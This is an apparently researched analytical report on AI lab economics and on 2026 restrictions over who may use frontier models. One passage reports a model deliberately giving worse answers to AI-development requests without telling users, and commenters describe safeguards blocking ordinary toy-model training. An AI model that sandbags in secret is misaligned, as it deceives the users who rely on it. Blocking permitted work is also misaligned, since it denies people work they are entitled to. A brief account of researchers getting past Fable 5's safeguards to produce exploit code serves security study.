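Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from business customers who paid by usage. The cost of revenue, which Kahn describes as the cost of the tokens served to customers, was $2.4 billion. Customers therefore paid almost seven times what Anthropic spent on serving them.

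This is probably the source of the 85% margin in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, since the figures match. Other published margins subtract different costs. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing and infrastructure for research, but that can't all be compute, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a lower total for every use of compute, including serving customers. The $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives another measure that leaves out stock-based pay and some other non-cash charges.

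| Costs subtracted from first-half revenue | Share of revenue left | Source of the cost or margin |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers ($2.4 billion) | 85% | Kahn |
| All compute and infrastructure ($8.9 billion) | 45% | EconoTimes |
| Operating costs, without stock-based pay and some other non-cash charges | 10% | Tully |
| All operating costs | −4% | EconoTimes |

The first row is hard to reconcile with prices at serving cost. The gap between prices and serving costs has also widened. Kahn reports that Anthropic's cost of revenue rose 135% in a year, which implies it was about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion. Serving costs fell from roughly 88% of revenue to 15%. Customers got better models over that year, but competition didn't force Anthropic to pass on most of its savings as lower prices.

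The last row is much closer to what competition should produce. Anthropic spent the whole markup and slightly more, largely on research, so its customers were paying for the next model. Economists expect something like this when firms with differing products compete for a long time, with prices well above marginal cost but little profit left after fixed costs. It is too early to say that Anthropic's market works this way, because the company is growing fast and choosing to spend ahead of its revenue. It might keep much more of the markup if it slowed down.

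The 85% figure also overstates the markup if extra compute costs more than average. By the pricing rule above, a lab with a true margin of 85% would lose only about 1.2% of its sales for each 1% rise in price. That is surprisingly little for a market where new models gain share so quickly. Marginal cost may be higher than the average cost in the accounts, because the lab has to serve the next customer with chips rented at short notice or taken from research. Anthropic may also be charging less than it could in order to grow.

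Third-quarter results support the first explanation. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter, while spending on compute rose by about $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each extra dollar of sales. Some of that compute was used for research, so 80 cents is an upper bound on the extra cost of serving customers. SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's incremental gross margin at nearly 90%. That estimate comes with a caution that it can't stand in for the other margins, and Sacra gives a similar caution about the company's ratio of revenue to compute spending, which fell from 2.08 to 1.72 that quarter.

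Prices also came under some pressure. Nolan reports that cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and suggests that competitors' price cuts may be responsible. That is only about 3% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been, but small cuts matter when the markup is already committed to other expenses. At the same volume, prices 10% lower would have eliminated Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half. Halving prices and selling twice as many tokens would have kept revenue the same but added about $2.4 billion in serving costs, which is more than that profit.

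### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while the company has committed to buying compute for years ahead. According to Sacra, its commitments had reached $895.4 billion by the November filing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future service. Williams (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the commitments.

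These contracts will relieve the shortage and lower costs if demand grows quickly enough, but they could start a price war if it doesn't. A lab that has to pay for its chips even when they sit idle is better off selling their use at almost any price than not selling it. Hotels discount empty rooms for the same reason. If several labs overbuilt at once, each would want to undercut the others to fill its capacity, and none could save much by shrinking. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, sees the roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue that comes from usage-based customers as directly exposed to falling token prices.

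Anthropic has some protection. The same customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and it has been offering discounts in return for multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Tully counted $630 billion of Anthropic's own commitments in the October filing and found that 70% by value were non-cancellable, so it could back out of some of them. It also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to survive a price war for a while. A smaller lab with similar contracts might not survive, and its exit would make it easier for the remaining labs to raise prices.

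### Competition among a lab's customers

Most people will buy products built on a lab's model, such as legal assistants, rather than buy tokens themselves. Competition among the companies that sell these products affects what the lab can charge. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, modelled a single lab that sells to two such companies. Each company cleans its own data, pays the lab to fine-tune the model on it, and pays again whenever the model is used. More fine-tuning improves the product, so its quality depends on spending by both the lab and the company.

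In the model, tougher price competition between the two companies can raise their profits and lower the lab's. A likely reason is that companies with thin margins gain less from improving their products, so the lab has to lower its fees to keep them buying. Qian and colleagues cite earlier work by Tyagi in which rivalry among buyers led a supplier to adjust its prices in a way that eased the pressure on them. Competition on quality, by contrast, makes the companies in the model spend more on improving their products, which raises the lab's profit and lowers their own.

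Consumers always gain from competition on quality, but they gain from policies that promote price competition only when compute or data preparation is expensive. When both are cheap, consumers lose more from reduced investment in quality than they gain from lower prices. Cheaper compute benefits consumers and the lab, but it can reduce the profits of the companies between them.

These results assume a single lab, but a company with a second supplier doesn't have to accept what the first one charges. After Anthropic launched a legal product that competed with Spellbook, a contract-review company, Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI, according to Sacra, which cites *Forbes*. The results apply better to a market where one lab has pulled far ahead, or where a government lets only one lab sell.

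### A commodity market for inference

Making AI output easier to compare could push prices closer to cost. Buyers often can't tell whether an answer is correct even after they receive it, so they pay for an expensive model to be safe. Sarantinos (2026), in *The Graded Kilobyte*, proposes to fix this by trading AI output on exchanges, like corn or electricity.

Customers would pay for each kilobyte of output, measured after a standard program compresses it, and nothing for input or hidden reasoning. Compression shrinks repetitive text, so a lab would gain little from padding its answers. The law firm's list of risky clauses from the first section might compress to about 2 kilobytes, so the lab would have to charge roughly 11 cents per kilobyte to collect the same 22 cents. At that rate, a firm that submitted its entire archive for a one-word answer would pay a fraction of a cent. Sarantinos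 accepts that such requests would be underpriced, but expects labs to average the cost over all their customers, as insurers do.

An independent grader would measure quality. It would write test questions that no model could have seen in training, and slip questions with known answers into ordinary traffic, about one in every 2,000 requests. The strongest public model would define Grade 100, and other models would get lower grades, such as 97 or 85. The grader would make money by buying model access wholesale and reselling it at a slightly higher price. Once it handled enough business, labs could bid in auctions held every five minutes, and customers could buy access months ahead at a fixed price.

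The scheme would probably work best for middling grades, where many models qualify and customers now stick with familiar names. A customer who needed only Grade 85 could buy from the cheapest qualified seller, and competition would push prices much closer to cost. Labs would then have less money to pay for training. Sarantinos argues that they would benefit in another way, because a lab that halved its reasoning costs could keep the saving while the price per kilobyte stayed the same. That benefit would last only until rivals found the same saving.

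Keeping prices close to cost is harder for grade 100, because by definition few labs can supply it, and sometimes only one. An auction with one or two sellers can produce high prices even if it measures quality well. Sarantinos gives the example of the electricity pool in England and Wales, where two generating companies controlled most of the capacity and could profit by holding some back when demand peaked. The proposal's safeguards are to buy less as the price rises and to let customers run open-weight models on their own hardware, which helps only when those models can do the work.

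## When would a lab gain by keeping its best model to itself?

A lab with a better model than anyone else could sell access at a high price. It could also refuse to sell and use the model to build its own software, speed up its own research or run its own businesses. Selling is the better choice when

revenue − serving cost − profits lost to buyers > value of the same compute in the lab's own use

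"Profits lost to buyers" covers what the lab loses when customers use the model to compete with the lab or to copy the model. The value on the right is also what remains after paying to run the chips.

Compute matters because a lab can copy a model almost for free but needs chips to run each copy, and a chip used to review a customer's contract can't run a research experiment at the same time. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) guessed that $100,000 of compute might do $1 million worth of AI researchers' work. At Anthropic's average markup in the first half of 2026, the same compute would have brought in a little under $700,000 from customers.

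On those numbers, a lab should move chips from customers to research until the last $100,000 of compute earns the same in both uses. The returns even out because the first AI researchers get the most promising projects, leaving less for the hundred-thousandth to do, and because a lab that serves fewer customers can charge the rest more. A chip shortage is therefore a good reason to sell less of a model or raise its price, but not to stop selling it. A lab would refuse to sell at all only if it expected buyers to do it serious damage.

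A lab that withholds its best model can still earn revenue by selling older ones. The job from the last section is worth $100 if the model succeeds and costs $1 per attempt to serve. Suppose the lab's new model succeeds 95% of the time and its old one 90%. If a rival sells a model at cost that also succeeds 90% of the time, the lab can earn a profit of $5 per attempt from the new model and nothing from the old. If the rival's model succeeds only 20% of the time, the lab can earn $75 from the new model and $70 from the old. Withholding the new model costs the lab $5 per attempt in both cases, which is its entire profit when the race is close but only a fifteenth of it when the lab has a long lead.

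### Building better products than customers can

Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology argued in July 2026 that a lab's best strategy depends on its lead. If one or two labs are far ahead, they should sell their models at a high markup. If several are tied, selling model access earns little and they should sell products instead. Kantrowitz thought OpenAI and Anthropic had narrow leads, and that a lab in that position may do best by building products with its newest model while competitors have only the previous generation. Anthropic already sells Claude Design and a programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI has built its own programming tool, Codex, into ChatGPT.

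This strategy has little time to work when the lab's lead is narrow. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That is long enough to launch a programming tool and win some users, but few large companies could test and adopt a new accounting system in that time. Withholding a model might extend the lead somewhat, because other developers couldn't train on its outputs. Buck and Anders suggest in *How useful is the information you get* that open-weight models were probably trained partly on the outputs of closed ones. Rival labs that do their own research would still catch up, and in a close race the lab would meanwhile give up most of its profit from selling access.

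A lab's products also tend to be limited to its own models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a merger between a model developer and a company that deploys the model. After the merger, the deployer no longer pays the developer a licence fee, so the merged firm gains more from adapting its product to the model. But in the main version of the analysis, it can't switch to a newcomer's model, even one that would be cheaper to adapt. The maker of an independent programming tool can use one lab's model for planning and another's for writing code, and can later replace both.

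### Giving competitors worse service

A lab can favour its own products without refusing to sell to competitors. When chips are busy, requests wait in a queue, and the lab can put its own application's requests first. A competitor's programming tool might call the model 200 times to finish one task, so an extra second per call would add more than three minutes, and users might conclude that the tool was slow.

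The same difference can have innocent causes. Besanson and Celani note that a lab's own application may run in the same building as the model, share stored results with it and send data through fewer network steps. The audit they propose would compare requests from the same region, under the same load and on the same type of contract. It would flag a gap of more than 15% in how long the slowest responses take, or in how often the service rejects requests, if the gap lasted a week and the lab had no documented reason for it.

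Whether a lab profits from giving a competitor worse service depends on where the competitor's users go. Suppose a competing tool has 100,000 users and the lab earns $10 a month in API profit from each. The lab slows the service and 10,000 of them leave. If 6,000 of those move to the lab's own tool, where it earns $30 a month from each, the lab gains $180,000 a month and loses $100,000, for a net gain of $80,000. But if the competitor responds by moving all its traffic to another lab, the first lab loses $1 million a month. Even an 8% chance of that would make the slowdown lose money on average.

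Besanson's April 2026 companion paper works out this trade-off formally. In its model, a lab treats competitors worse when it earns more from each user of its own application, and better when API access is expensive or competitors would readily leave. The paper also describes a strategy in which the lab treats everyone equally while customers are deciding what to build on, then lets service decline until staying is only just better than switching. Since moving software between labs currently takes little programming, a lab can't yet let service decline much before customers switch.

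Besanson also estimated how much worse service each company's incentives would lead it to give competitors than its own products. On a scale where full service quality is 1, the predicted gap was 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and only 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and API customers, so it has more to lose by annoying them. Its incentive to favour its own products is stronger in programming tools, where Claude Code had 54% of the market and competes with tools built on Anthropic's API. These estimates describe incentives, not observed conduct, and many of the inputs are Besanson's judgements. Besanson found no public evidence of preferential treatment in programming tools as of April 2026.

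### Cutting off a competitor

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its service to build competing products or models. Read literally, that could cover many software companies, since Anthropic now sells software for programming, design and legal work. In practice, Anthropic still sells to companies whose tools compete with Claude Code.

OpenAI went further with Cursor, a popular AI programming tool, after SpaceX bought it. On 28 August 2026 it told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, this was the longest notice the contract provided, and Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

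OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms. SpaceX now owns xAI, a rival lab, and Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. This fits the "profits lost to buyers" in the comparison above, because a customer had become part of a company that might copy the model. But OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes with Cursor, so the decision would have made commercial sense even if OpenAI trusted Musk.

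Cursor had little trouble finding alternatives. It already offered Grok 4.5, which it developed with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). The investor Tunguz reports that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic and that Anthropic increased Cursor's allocation of Claude on the day of the announcement. Tunguz sees the episode as part of the market dividing into closed camps. It could equally show competition working, since Anthropic chose to sell more to a company that competes with Claude Code and belongs to a rival lab.

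### Speeding up the lab's own research

A model that can do AI research is worth more to a lab than the salaries it saves, because the research also produces the next model. Selling it would help rivals build their next models too. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected labs or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced programming or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the circumstances.

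The most common argument for keeping such models in-house was competitive advantage, raised in 12 interviews, followed by scarce compute, raised in ten. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited many of the participants for their work on self-improving AI, so the researchers interviewed were far from a random sample. A year later labs were still selling strong programming models to the public, so either the prediction was wrong or models weren't yet good enough at research for labs to gain by withholding them.

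*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops a series of models that are increasingly good at AI research. It sells the first, Agent-1, after competitors match its previous model. By January 2027 it has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its progress on algorithms, but it doesn't release the model. OpenBrain's official reason is that Agent-2 is dangerous, but the company actually wants to concentrate on research.

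By March OpenBrain has Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Progress on algorithms is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because programming is no longer the bottleneck. In June, running 250,000 copies takes 6% of the company's compute, while experiments take 25%. OpenBrain sells nothing from this generation until July, when trailing American companies release models nearly as capable as the one OpenBrain had in January. It then launches Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 but costs a tenth as much. In the four months customers waited for it, OpenBrain made progress that would have taken at least 16 months without AI.

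The scenario is a guess, and its timing has already slipped. In the original forecasts, 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but the median estimates were later, and a July 2025 update moved the forecast for superhuman programming back by another year and a half. The sequence of decisions is more useful than the dates. OpenBrain withholds its best model while it is far ahead, but competition still forces it to sell something just good enough to beat what rivals offer. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected labs to do much the same by training a large model, keeping it, and using it to train the cheaper models they sell.

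A lab may also try to sell a model while withholding one use of it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it planned for the model to give worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that this plan was on page 13 of the model's technical document, which said users wouldn't see the change. Anthropic's reason, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, was that relying on its terms alone would help the companies "most willing to violate these terms".

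After an outcry, Anthropic replaced the hidden restriction within two days. It used a classifier, a program that detects certain requests, as it did for other sensitive subjects. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* credited the company for moving quickly but said it hadn't fully restored trust. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy".

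If this kind of filter worked perfectly, a lab would have much less reason to withhold a model, because it could sell to law firms and hospitals without helping rival labs. But it is hard to make one work well, because much of the work of building a model is ordinary programming. In comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum post, one researcher reported that Fable blocked work on training even toy models, while another reported using it on several small language models without trouble.

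### Running businesses directly

Some knowledge loses value when more people have it. Suppose a lab has a model that can spot mispriced shares, and earns $1 million a year as the only one trading with it. If the lab sells the model to a second firm, the two compete for the same trades and prices correct sooner, so their combined earnings might fall to $500,000 a year, or $250,000 each. The lab would need $750,000 a year from the second firm to make up its loss, but that firm would pay at most $250,000. The lab therefore earns more by keeping the model and trading on its own account.

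In contract review, by contrast, a law firm in Leeds that gets a better model takes nothing from one in Lyon, so the lab can charge both. The lab could open its own law firm, but it would need lawyers, clients and insurance, and would still reach only a fraction of the market. One frontier-lab researcher told Field and colleagues that labs had "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, since they know far less about every field other than AI. Drug discovery is in between. A patent rewards the first company to find a drug, but that company still has to run clinical trials, which take years however good its model is. Anthropic has bought a biotechnology company, Coefficient Bio, which could help it enter that business, but the purchase doesn't show that it plans to reserve its best model for drug discovery.

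This argument therefore applies best to a few fields where one side's gain is another's loss. Even there, the lab could keep its newest model for its own use, such as trading, and sell the previous one. Trading profits are also limited, because once the lab's trades have corrected a price, running another thousand copies of the model won't earn the same money again.

### Why labs keep selling

The most common reason Field and colleagues heard for expecting public release, raised in ten interviews, was that labs need money. A startup founder said that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue to do it. A lab inside a large technology company has more freedom because its parent can fund it with profits from advertising or cloud computing. By that reasoning, Google could withhold a model for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic could.

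A lab that keeps its best model to itself might still find other sources of money. In *Model access for third-parties*, a commenter asked how labs could keep revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The post's author replied that labs could sell existing models to more customers and give investors private demonstrations, and that governments might pay. The author saw perhaps a 10% chance that the models of mid-2026 would be the last to go on general sale.

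Withholding also works poorly if only one lab does it. If OpenAI withholds the best model, customers will buy the second-best from Anthropic, which can then spend the money on catching up. Withholding could work better for a lab that was far ahead, because it could still lead the market with an older model. It could also work better if every leading lab decided at about the same time that research was worth more than sales. If research became valuable enough, each lab might stop selling its best model without any agreement between them, because selling it would use compute the lab wanted for research.

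A lab that competes with one customer can also damage its reputation with others and lose bargaining power over them. The contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI once Anthropic became a competitor. Other customers can protect themselves in advance by building software that works with several labs' models, which makes them quicker to leave over price too.

In a July 2026 interview, Sam Altman rejected the idea of a lab keeping its best models to itself. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, according to Kantrowitz, and he called the concentration of power over AI "terrifying". The statement would make a later reversal more embarrassing but doesn't rule one out. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to reassure developers that summer, because it depended on their business and was preparing to go public.

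### How far ahead internal models are

Labs always have some lead over their customers, because they have to test a model before they sell it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in March 2023. Buck and Anders count about seven months from the end of its initial training. They give ten months for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but they count from when news of the project got out, so OpenAI may have had the finished model for less time than that before releasing it.

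The lead seems to have shrunk since then. Buck and Anders estimate that working at a leading lab is now worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That figure covers everything an employee might learn about AI, including safety methods and company politics, so it doesn't directly measure how far public models trail internal ones. Buck and Anders think competition now makes labs release models soon after testing, but that a lab with a secure lead could wait longer. *Model access for third-parties* guesses that public models will probably trail the best internal ones by three to six months.

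It is hard to do better than guess when a lab would gain by keeping its best model to itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a lab's decisions about its internal models determine what the public gets and when, yet outsiders can't examine those decisions. Rules for AI products may not cover a model the lab classes as research. California requires labs to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally, but those reports go to a state office. Even a model on public sale can do more inside the lab. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore argues that disclosure should cover any model that does privileged work for its developer, whether or not customers can buy it.

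A three-month lead would also matter more if AI research sped up. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with figures from a forecast called the AI Futures model. The figures compare how many times faster software research would go with the best internal model, with one three months older, and with one six months older.

| Date in the forecast | Best internal model | Three months older | Six months older |
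|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |

In June 2028, a lab three months ahead of its customers would do software research about 1.4 times as fast as they could. Eight months later, the same lead would make it more than nine times as fast. The post's author expects the real difference to be smaller for most outsiders, who would use AI for other kinds of work.

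## Who decides which customers get the strongest models now?

For nearly six years after OpenAI opened its first API, labs alone chose their customers, and they turned few away once the early private tests ended. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its strongest model to about 50 organisations. By the end of June, the US government was also helping to choose customers.

Both were worried about hacking. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or a thief exploit it, and a lab that sells through an open API often can't tell which of them it is serving.

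### Anthropic's partner list

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it didn't plan to put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

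Anthropic shared the model with a group it called Project Glasswing. Eleven outside organisations joined at launch: the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, Apple, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defence, to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

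Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The contract review that costs the law firm from the first section 22 cents on Fable 5.2 would have cost about 68 cents on Mythos Preview, if Anthropic had given the firm access.

Anthropic's list of customers for its best model included Google, which trains rival models. The list therefore fits Anthropic's stated reason, security, better than a commercial reason such as keeping the model from competitors. But Anthropic was also short of chips that spring, so it gave up less revenue by limiting its customers than it would have with capacity to spare.

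On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced security models, while about 200 organisations now had one.

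In the same 2 June post, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough to sell such a model to everyone, and that as far as it knew, no other lab had either. A week later it put Fable 5 on general sale, which customers could hardly have predicted from the post. Fable 5 and the new Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, but Fable had classifiers that blocked most security work, while Mythos went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch, which may explain the speed.

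### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April but limited what it would do for different customers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access on 7 May. If an ordinary customer asks for a program that exploits a published flaw, GPT-5.5 refuses or offers something safer, such as a tool that checks whether a system has the flaw. For a verified defender, it writes the program. Only customers approved for GPT-5.5-Cyber can have the model try the program on a live system. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less often, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

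Security tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). So the public could buy a model with similar abilities, restricted by filters, within a month of Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos Preview. It is hard to judge whether Anthropic was too cautious or OpenAI too relaxed without knowing how many attacks each choice prevented.

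OpenAI now runs its security products under the name Daybreak, with two tiers of special access. Adults can apply for Daybreak Blue as individuals, but generally only approved businesses can get Daybreak Red. Applicants may have to describe their organisation and the defensive work they plan to do, and OpenAI forbids them to resell the access or build it into products for customers. The newest models have the tightest limits. Blue relaxes the filters on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires both Red and a separate approval.

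Anthropic now has a similar system. On 6 October it expanded its verification programme for security professionals to three tiers and said Glasswing's members would move into one of them. Biologists can apply through a separate programme. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 has the same price and underlying model as Fable 5.2.

Customers therefore can't get the extra abilities by paying more. OpenAI tells applicants that a contract or purchase alone doesn't guarantee access. A wealthy hedge fund that fails Anthropic's review can buy only the same Fable that a student can.

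### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that gave the government a role in model releases through a multi-step process.

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. Using the results, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
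2. A lab may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The lab and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical systems.

The order's wording puts the 30 days before the partners get the model and sets no limit on how long they then have it to themselves. A lab could follow the order exactly and still keep the public waiting much longer than 30 days. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, instead describes the 30 days as a review before public release.

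A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If a model earns well for about six months, 90 days is half of that. A delay hurts a lab most when its rivals can keep releasing models. If officials delayed every American lab equally, each would lose less to the others, but foreign labs could catch up.

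Taking part is voluntary. Under section 3(c) of the order, officials cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for mandatory licensing or approval of new models. This gives labs only limited protection, because section 5 preserves the powers that other laws already give government departments. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

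### The shutdown of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US government directive to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

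The directive relied on export-control law, which lets the government require a licence before a company supplies sensitive goods, software or technology to foreigners. Under US rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export even if that person is in California. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the government's stated concerns included "emerging and foundational technologies", a category Congress wrote into export law in 2018.

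A company that ships chips abroad usually knows where they are going, but a lab with an open API may know little more about a user than an email address and a payment card. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If labs add such checks, the government could cut off foreigners next time without disturbing Americans. A similar order would then be easier for the government to issue, because fewer American businesses would complain.

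The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and sold Claude through its cloud service.

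Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models could also find the flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write the one demonstration attack. If these results are right, the shutdown took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government's letter contained no specific evidence against it.

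On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter reported by Fortune (2026). Four days later the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. The department dropped its licence requirement in return for security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. DW reported that these included proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

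Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier blocks more harmless programming requests too, so customers got back a slightly more restrictive product. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, ahead of customers, and to provide staff and a large amount of compute for testing.

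Foreign partners waited longest for Mythos 5. The 26 June approval covered only some US organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for Glasswing's international members.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved companies

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 after the company had been showing the model to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

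The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the approved organisations could also use versions with weaker safeguards. Everyone else had to wait even for Luna, the cheap version.

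OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public than Altman had to staff. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to partners whose participation OpenAI had "shared with the government". The company also wrote that the arrangement shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and security teams who needed them. It said it had agreed to the limits because it thought this was the best route to a general release within weeks.

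On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6, after tests by a Commerce Department centre and meetings with officials. A White House official disputed this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

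Both accounts could be accurate. No law required OpenAI to wait for approval, but the Commerce Department had forced a rival's best model off the market two weeks before the preview, so OpenAI had good reason not to treat a request as optional.

Later in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. The June order had called for such a body to coordinate searches for flaws and the distribution of repairs. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a CNBC source described a much larger role, in which Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of which companies could use new AI models. Quartz (2026) carried the same story, but both outlets relied on CNBC's one unnamed source. The report is plausible, given what had happened with GPT-5.6, but it is weak evidence about how Gold Eagle works in practice.

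### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In an earlier article for the center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step created a licence, but that the steps together work like one because the government now sets the standard for a model, helps decide who gets it early and influences when the public can buy it. Other labs also saw from the June directive what could happen if they didn't cooperate.

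People with different politics concluded that the June order had in effect created a mandatory approval system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes this argument. The Next Web reported that an unnamed AI executive compared the system to European licensing.

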